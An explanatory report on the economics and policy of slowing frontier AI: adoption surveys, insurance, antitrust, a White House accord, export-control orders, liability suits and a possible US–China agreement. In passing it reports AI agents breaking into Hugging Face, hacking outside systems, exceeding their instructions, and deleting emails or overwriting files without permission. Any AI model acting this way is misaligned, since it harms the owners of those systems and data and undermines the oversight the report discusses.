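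The reported share of businesses using AI depends heavily on how the Bureau words its question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", so a builder who uses AI only to write advertisements counts as a user. The reported share jumped from 10 percent in October (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*) to 17.3 percent in November. Hardly any of that jump can be real growth. The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the new question, the Bureau explains that the term used to be AI.

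### Did adoption slow after the summer's incidents?

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the news frightened business users, the share using AI should have fallen, or at least risen more slowly. Each row below averages six surveys, which together cover every group of businesses once.

| Twelve weeks ending | Average share using AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
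| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 19 April | 18.9% | +1.0 points |
| 12 July | 20.8% | +1.9 points |
| 4 October | 23.3% | +2.5 points |

The share rose fastest in the period that included the break-in and the pauses that followed it.

A small effect could still have escaped notice. Allen reports about 20,000 replies to each survey. If they were a simple random sample, chance alone could produce a difference between two surveys of up to

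1.96 × √(2 × 0.22 × 0.78 / 20,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The margin of error is about 0.3 points for the difference between two 12-week averages and about 0.6 points for a change in the rate of growth. The true margins are somewhat wider because the Bureau gives some replies more weight than others. The survey would therefore probably have missed the effect of a warning that kept one business in 200 from adopting AI, but would probably have detected the effect if it had been one in 50. In early February the reported share fell by 1.4 points from one survey to the next and then recovered.

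Businesses' own forecasts from before the incidents are another baseline. Yu and colleagues report that in late April, 23.0 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By 4 October, with the survey wording unchanged, 24.6 percent were using it. Such forecasts used to be inaccurate. TechInformed, summarising a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, says that in 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025 the forecasts were close, with just over 20 percent of businesses expecting to use AI and just over 21 percent doing so.

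The incidents may still have slowed adoption. Developers released better models during the same months, and adoption might have grown even faster without the incidents. The survey also counts a business as a user even if it only drafts one letter with AI. A firm that took AI agents off its customer database in August would still have answered yes if it used AI for anything else.

Payments data come closer to measuring how much businesses rely on AI. Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and bill payment, tracks its customers' spending. TechInformed reports that 56 percent of them paid for AI in July 2026, and that the median adopter spent $12 per employee a month, compared with $7,401 among the top 1 percent. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says the share was more than half in September and had risen steadily since late 2022. The post refers to "all businesses",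 but Ramp's figures cover only its own customers, who use AI far more than the businesses in the Census survey.

It is too early to know how buyers reacted to OpenAI's decision on 28 September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Bureau changed its question two surveys later, and the share then dipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent before reaching 25.0. A dip that small could come from the new wording or from chance.

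### Why businesses adopt AI, and why they do not

The BEA paper, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, uses a 2019 Census survey in which businesses reported why they had adopted AI between 2016 and 2018. The most common reasons were to improve the quality or reliability of a process, to upgrade outdated processes, to automate tasks and to offer a wider range of products. Competitive pressure is not among these four, but a firm may decide that its process is outdated because a competitor has a better one, so rivalry may still have mattered. The survey also predates ChatGPT. Buyers may feel the fear of missing out that Choi and colleagues model among developers, but a question about business aims would not reveal it.

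The Census Bureau's winter questionnaire asked businesses why they were not using AI. NC Commerce, North Carolina's commerce department, published the main answers from businesses in the state that did not plan to use it in the next six months. They could choose more than one:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge | 22% |
| Privacy or security | 22% |
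| Technology not mature enough | 13% |
| Too expensive | 7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% |

The department shows only selected answers, which do not include legal risk. The answers also come from businesses in only one state and predate the incidents of 2026. Still, most of the businesses thought they had no use for AI, and a warning cannot deter a business that was not going to buy it. At most 35 percent named immature technology or concerns about privacy or security, and the share is lower if some named both.

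Concern about privacy does not keep the most exposed industries from using AI either. In the survey that ended on 3 May, 33.9 percent of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Health care, which holds some of the most sensitive records, has stayed slightly above the national rate. Finance, insurance and health care also have more paperwork for AI to do, which seems to outweigh the risk.

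### What happened when employers learned what AI can do

Information can change a business's plans. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They emailed more than 80,000 addresses and analysed 1,736 replies, mostly from small firms.

Each adviser first estimated how much of the work in four tax occupations a computer could already do. The experimenters then randomly divided the advisers into four groups. The control group saw only its own estimates again. The other three also saw figures from a government research institute for the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled ones, or all four. Nearly all the advisers had given estimates lower than the institute's figures, which ranged from 57 percent of core tasks for auditors to 100 percent for tax clerks.

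Advisers who saw all four figures raised their estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average. Brüll and colleagues calculate that a change of this size increased plans to adopt AI by 9.4 points, from 71.15 percent. It also raised expected profit growth by 2.6 points but had no detectable effect on plans to hire or dismiss staff, or on the job advertisements the firms posted over the following months.

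The 9.4 points measure intentions, which are easy to state. Most advisers planned to adopt some form of generative AI, but more than two-thirds of the smallest firms never used it. The experiment included one small test of behaviour, a link to information about AI tools for tax work. Among advisers who had not heard of such tools, the new information raised the share who clicked the link by 2.4 points, from about 81 percent.

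The advisers had also received good news, since a machine that can do more of a clerk's work lets the firm serve more clients. To test warnings of danger in the same way, researchers would show some employers evidence about AI's errors, leaks or catastrophic risks and compare their plans with those of a control group. The German result cannot replace such an experiment, because employers may respond quite differently to information that gives them no prospect of profit, especially if most of the harm would fall on other people.

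### Which dangers a buyer pays for

A business that buys AI bears the loss when its chatbot misleads a customer, when staff leak confidential data into an AI tool, when someone sues over either, or when an agent damages its files. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mentions incidents in which agents running on OpenClaw deleted emails without permission and overwrote files without a backup. But the business loses almost nothing extra if a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon, or if the developer's next model escapes control.

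Suppose AI saves a business $50,000 a year, and consider two warnings:

- **A leak that would cost the business $2 million.** The warning raises the yearly probability from 1 to 3 percent. The expected loss rises from $20,000 to $60,000, which is more than the saving, so the business stops using AI.
- **A catastrophe that would destroy the business, which is worth $10 million.** The warning raises the yearly probability from 1 to 5 percent, and the expected loss from $100,000 to $500,000. But the business faces nearly all of that loss whether or not it buys AI. If it is one of a million equal customers, and the danger is proportional to sales, cancelling its subscription saves it 50 cents.

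The owner therefore has no financial reason to act on the second warning. A leading developer is in a different position because it can noticeably reduce the danger by slowing down on its own.

Some warnings are about both kinds of danger. Agents that exceed their instructions in a test may do the same on a customer's network, so the Hugging Face break-in gave buyers a selfish reason to be careful. The cheapest response would have been to limit what agents could access rather than give up AI, and the Census question would not have detected that change.

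Yu and colleagues suggest that risk slows buyers down. They used a language model to score how far each S&P 500 company had adopted AI, based on its annual reports. In 2025, 11 percent had built AI deeply into their business and another 10 percent used it in production, up from a combined 5 percent in 2022. To explain why adoption is still limited, the paper cites Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for gradual adoption. But their argument is about what is best for society, and in their model firms left to themselves adopt too early. The paper's other explanations, that AI is not yet accurate enough for many tasks and that reorganising a company is difficult, fit the behaviour of self-interested buyers better.

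### Bans after leaks

If buyers respond mainly to dangers that harm them directly, they should react fastest to leaks of their own data. In spring 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and by early May the company had banned staff from using generative AI tools on its devices. Apple restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT the same month because it feared similar leaks. Both companies objected to losing control of their data, and they returned to the technology once they had arrangements they trusted. Samsung presented its own model that November, and Apple built ChatGPT into its phones in 2024.

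A company can also restrict AI use without banning it. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at a large consulting firm that forbids staff to put client information into prompts. Such rules are hard to enforce because managers struggle to tell whether a colleague used ChatGPT. In the experiment, managers undervalued analysts' contributions to work done with ChatGPT, which gives analysts a reason to hide that they used it.

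A ban on AI may reduce official use more than actual use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms reported using it in a business function. Some of the difference may come from staff using AI without a formal decision by the firm.

### What insurers add

Insurers have a reason to worry about many businesses relying on the same AI model, a danger that each business can ignore. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $100,000 because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer will nearly always pay between $8 million and $12 million a year. If all the businesses rely on one model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but about once a century it will owe $1 billion. Each business faces the same 1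 percent risk in both cases.

Higher premiums or the standard exclusions described earlier could make buyers take account of that shared danger, but adoption kept rising while insurers were seeking permission to use the exclusions. This is only weak evidence that exclusions don't slow adoption, since few businesses may have lost cover yet. Insurers also respond only to losses they might have to pay, so they have little reason to raise the price of an ordinary policy because of a catastrophe it would not cover.

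Yuan and colleagues simulated the opposite case, in which businesses can buy insurance against AI failures. A language model made the decisions of 300 imaginary firms over 300 days. By the end, 84.38 percent of the firms had adopted AI when insurance was available, compared with 74.97 percent when it was not. An average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt when insurance was available, compared with 4.33 when it was not.

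These figures describe simulated firms and come from three runs of each version. Even without insurance, adoption was about three times the rate in the Census survey. The simulation also leaves out any tendency of insured firms to become less careful. The direction of the result is plausible, because a business that can pass a loss on to an insurer has less to fear from it. For the same reason, cheap insurance could make buyers less responsive to warnings, unless insurers raised prices when the danger grew.

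### How hard do customers and investors punish an unsafe seller?

Buyers can also put pressure on developers by leaving one after an accident. The classic evidence on such punishment comes from product recalls. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman measured how far the shares of drug companies and carmakers fell, relative to the market, when the companies recalled a product. Shareholders lost much more than it cost to repair or destroy the faulty goods. Competitors' shares fell too.

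If that is right, the market gives companies a strong reason to avoid recalls. But when George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988, correcting what they saw as errors in the data, they found little evidence of significant losses. In 1996, Brad Barber and Masako Darrough studied American and Japanese carmakers and again found that shareholders lost money. The estimated penalty therefore depends on the sample and the method. A fall in the share price also reflects expected lawsuits and new regulation as well as lost customers, so it does not show how much of the punishment came from buyers.

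Recalls are also an easy case for the market, because drivers need working brakes for their own safety. A business that buys AI has the same kind of interest in a model that doesn't leak the business's data, but much less interest in one that doesn't help strangers build weapons.

Customers move between AI developers. FRED Blog reports that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI as the AI supplier paid by the largest share of Ramp's businesses. The Hugging Face break-in cannot have started this shift, because OpenAI's share had stopped growing around the end of 2025 and Anthropic's growth accelerated early in 2026, months before the break-in. Even if some customers left OpenAI because of the break-in, those who moved to Anthropic or Google punished one developer without reducing the demand for AI.

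## What could make a slowdown bind every competitor?

In the running example, a firm without rivals waits if the probability of disaster is above 5 percent, but having a rival raises that threshold to 12.5 percent. A rule that made the rival wait too would bring the threshold back to 5 percent, because the firm would no longer lose customers by waiting. Society's threshold, which counts harm to outsiders, is only 2 percent. If the probability is between 2 and 5 percent, firms would release even without competitive pressure, so someone who counts that harm would have to set the limit.

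### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer should set up:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release
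- An internal team that checks whether those controls work
- An outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- A committee of independent directors who hear from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems

A warning could then reach directors even if managers preferred to ignore it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a same-day New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

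But the accord does not say how dangerous a model must be before a company has to delay it, and a company that ignores its auditor faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

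| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. The standards are also internal, so an auditor can report that a company broke its own rules but has no common standard for judging those rules too weak. As Gan found, each lab can still choose its own speed. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

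The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards. Those meetings could produce something closer to a common rule, but rivals may break the law by agreeing on one.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law forbids agreements that restrict competition. An agreement between two developers not to release new models before March would give customers less than competition would have, and American courts usually condemn agreements between rivals to restrict output without considering the rivals' reasons. Courts judge other cooperation, such as sharing a test for dangerous behaviour, by the "rule of reason", weighing its harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

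Under US antitrust law, safety is hard to count as a benefit to competition. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that judges may not ask whether competition is good or bad. AI developers who defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would make much the same argument.

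Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a group of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a special antitrust exemption for AI but thought official guidance would help. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue for three times their losses.

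Four subscribers to AI services sued the companies behind Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini on 18 September, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claim that the companies made an illegal deal on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. The claim looks weak, since praising an essay is not the same as promising to slow down, and Google and OpenAI kept releasing models that autumn. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against further talks with competitors about slowing down.

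Amodei has asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety. Both can be right, because companies can improve their own safeguards without a waiver. But a waiver for conversations would not cover an agreement to slow down. Congress would have to pass a law protecting the agreed limits themselves, such as a minimum testing period, from both government and private lawsuits. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

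### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told an audience in September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same complaint from the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

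The cigarette companies' 1998 settlement, which shielded them from cheaper competitors, gives these critics some support.

However, this argument is stronger against a private agreement than against a public rule. If the government sets the testing period, the companies have nothing to agree on and need no exemption. The rule can also spare small firms by applying only above a certain amount of computing power, as Amodei proposes. A newcomer that grew past the limit would face costs that its larger rivals could bear more easily, so the objection still partly applies. Ferguson is a vice chair of the government task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the six companies, so officials who distrust private coordination have been willing to arrange some coordination themselves.

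### Government orders

A government that can stop a release does not have to wait for companies to agree. The Trump administration moved toward such control in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could offer them again from 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6.

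*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) says the executive order creates a licensing system in practice, although the order states that it does not require a licence. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the proposed vetting made some in the industry wish for the style of regulation they had under President Biden.

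The export-control order shows that a government can take a product off the market much faster than it can pass a law. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and Anthropic's rivals could use that time to win its customers. An order against one company works much like a voluntary pause by that company alone.

The government's discretion is also a problem because developers cannot easily prepare for a test if they don't know what result would block a release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to share information about its testing framework. By contrast, when Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, its maker knew it had to show the drug was safe. Developers who don't know the criteria may also become less willing to look for dangers or to report the ones they find. And when the government is already in a dispute with a company, as it was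 with Anthropic over military uses, unpublished criteria make it hard for outsiders to tell whether an order is about safety.

Amodei welcomed the June executive order as a step towards a larger role for government, but argued that any power to block models needs safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### What a law could require

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Lifland quotes much of the detail:

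- **Risk assessment:** a company assesses the danger whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit:** a company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
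- **Pacing:** the government can stop companies from training or deploying models whose capabilities have passed a set threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

A bad test result would then have the same consequences for every company under the law. How much restraint it produced would depend on what the government had to prove. Anthropic has supported three different versions of the power to block a model:

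| Proposal | When the government could block a model | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | An outside assessment finds an unacceptable risk in one of four areas | A government agency, or private organisations it authorises |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The government shows a court that there is an imminent risk of catastrophe | Evaluators who need no licence |
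| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | The model presents an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined administrative process | Government agencies, or organisations they license |

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, a test that suggested a 4 percent chance of disaster might not be enough to stop a release, because a court could find that the catastrophe was not imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. A federal law that replaced stronger state rules could leave developers less restricted than before.

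The November version would also let the government act before release, while a company is still training a model or using it internally. This matters because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Lifland thinks the government should have this authority, but he doubts that officials can avoid contested judgments about which models are too dangerous, since the science of measuring those risks is immature. His group puts more hope in limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power more easily than danger, though such a limit would slow harmless research too.

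Lifland's group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

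A rigid law can also direct effort to the wrong dangers. Amodei says that when Anthropic wrote fixed lists of safety requirements for itself, requirements that mattered very little could take up 95 percent of its compliance work. A company can rewrite its own policy quickly, but Congress may take years to correct a law. This is a reason to let an agency update the tests, which gives the agency more discretion.

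### How much would people lose by waiting?

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei has a personal reason to take this delay seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a two-month delay would lose about 167,000 lives. If an AI disaster would kill all 8 billion people, that delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, as long as it reduced the probability of disaster by more than about 0.002 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce it by about 0.125 points. These thresholds are so low that the case for delay depends mainly on whether anyone would use the time to make AI safer, since merely postponing the same danger would lose lives without saving any.

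Much of the medical benefit also depends on things other than the speed of AI, such as drug approval. Amodei estimates that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Faster approval of good drugs could therefore make up for a few months' delay in AI research.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

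The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. If a new model raised the company's sales by a tenth, or about $130 million a week, the maximum fine would equal roughly 15 weeks of the extra sales. A company certain of being fined that much would give up a few months of those extra sales to comply, but the fine alone might not make it wait a year.

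The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger threat. But the order would cover only the European market, so the company could keep selling the model elsewhere. The law therefore binds every competitor that wants European customers, though it may not slow the development of frontier models.

### Making companies pay for the harm

Damages raise the share of the harm that a firm bears. In the running example, the firm with a rival gains 25 by releasing early, and a disaster would do harm of 1,000:

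| Damages the firm expects to pay | It waits if the probability of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 200 | 12.5% |
| 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 1,250 | 2% |

A court could bring the firm down to society's threshold only by charging it more than the cost of the harm it did, because part of the firm's gain comes from taking customers from its rival.

State governments have begun to test this approach. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. These cases are mainly about harm to ChatGPT's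 own users.

California's 16 November suit is closer to the dangers that worry AI researchers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), the state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A penalty would make OpenAI pay for harm to an outsider, Hugging Face. Ignoring staff warnings would also become more expensive if a court treated them as proof that the company could have foreseen the harm.

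Amodei describes the economic damage from the break-in as minimal. If a court awarded only that loss, the payment would be tiny compared with the danger the incident revealed. A penalty based on how recklessly the company behaved could be larger.

Damages also stop being an adequate deterrent when the harm exceeds the company's value, because limited liability caps what its owners can lose. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, so a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. OpenAI's owners could lose at most about 14 percent of that amount.

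### Who would check that companies had slowed down?

A limit on training or research binds only if someone can tell when a company breaks it. A tester who receives a model just before launch cannot know whether the company has already used it to build another model. Amodei wants evaluators from outside organisations such as METR to work inside each company permanently. They would see how models are trained as well as the finished product, check whether the company keeps its promises, and report incidents.

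Anthropic said in November that it had begun working with such evaluators. METR used internal data to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models. A pacing rule would need this kind of figure, but the estimate does not measure whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

Evaluators could also reduce the antitrust problem. An organisation working inside several companies could confirm that each was keeping to a limit without sharing its plans with the others. But it would have to report quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, detection that is only somewhat faster can at first make rivals less willing to stop, because each waits for proof that the other has stopped.

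Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Bank supervisors have legal powers but do not always use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, 31 of its supervisors' findings were unresolved. An evaluator invited in by an AI company has less power than a bank supervisor. The company could limit the evaluator's access or ignore the advice, unless a law protected that access and specified who must act on a bad report.

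### Would China pause?

A law that bound every American company would still not bind their foreign rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to a pause, saying that China would not join it and that if the Chinese pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios).

How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on the size of its lead. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculates from test scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a larger gap in hacking. These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the real lead could be longer or shorter.

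A waiting period that delayed the automation of AI research by two months would use up a sixth of a 12-month lead, but two-thirds of a three-month one. The objection is reasonable if the lead is short and China keeps racing. The loss might be somewhat smaller in practice, because Chinese developers can learn from American releases and would have less to copy if those releases slowed.

Amodei would restrict exports of advanced chips to protect the American lead, while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Lifland thinks this would not provide enough time. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any estimate of the lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the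 United States could without losing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and tracks the chips needed for them. Public pressure for a deal is also growing, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement would be harder to reach than the Montreal Protocol, which let companies sell substitutes for CFCs, because there is no known substitute for what China and the United States each hope to gain from winning the AI race.

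Bessent's claim also leaves open the most important question, whether China would pause if each side could check that the other had paused. It might, even if it would refuse while the United States races. In a prisoner's dilemma China would refuse in either case, but in a stag hunt its decision would depend on how dangerous it thought AI was and how much it trusted the United States. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not itself slow either country, but it could give both governments the same warning at the same time.
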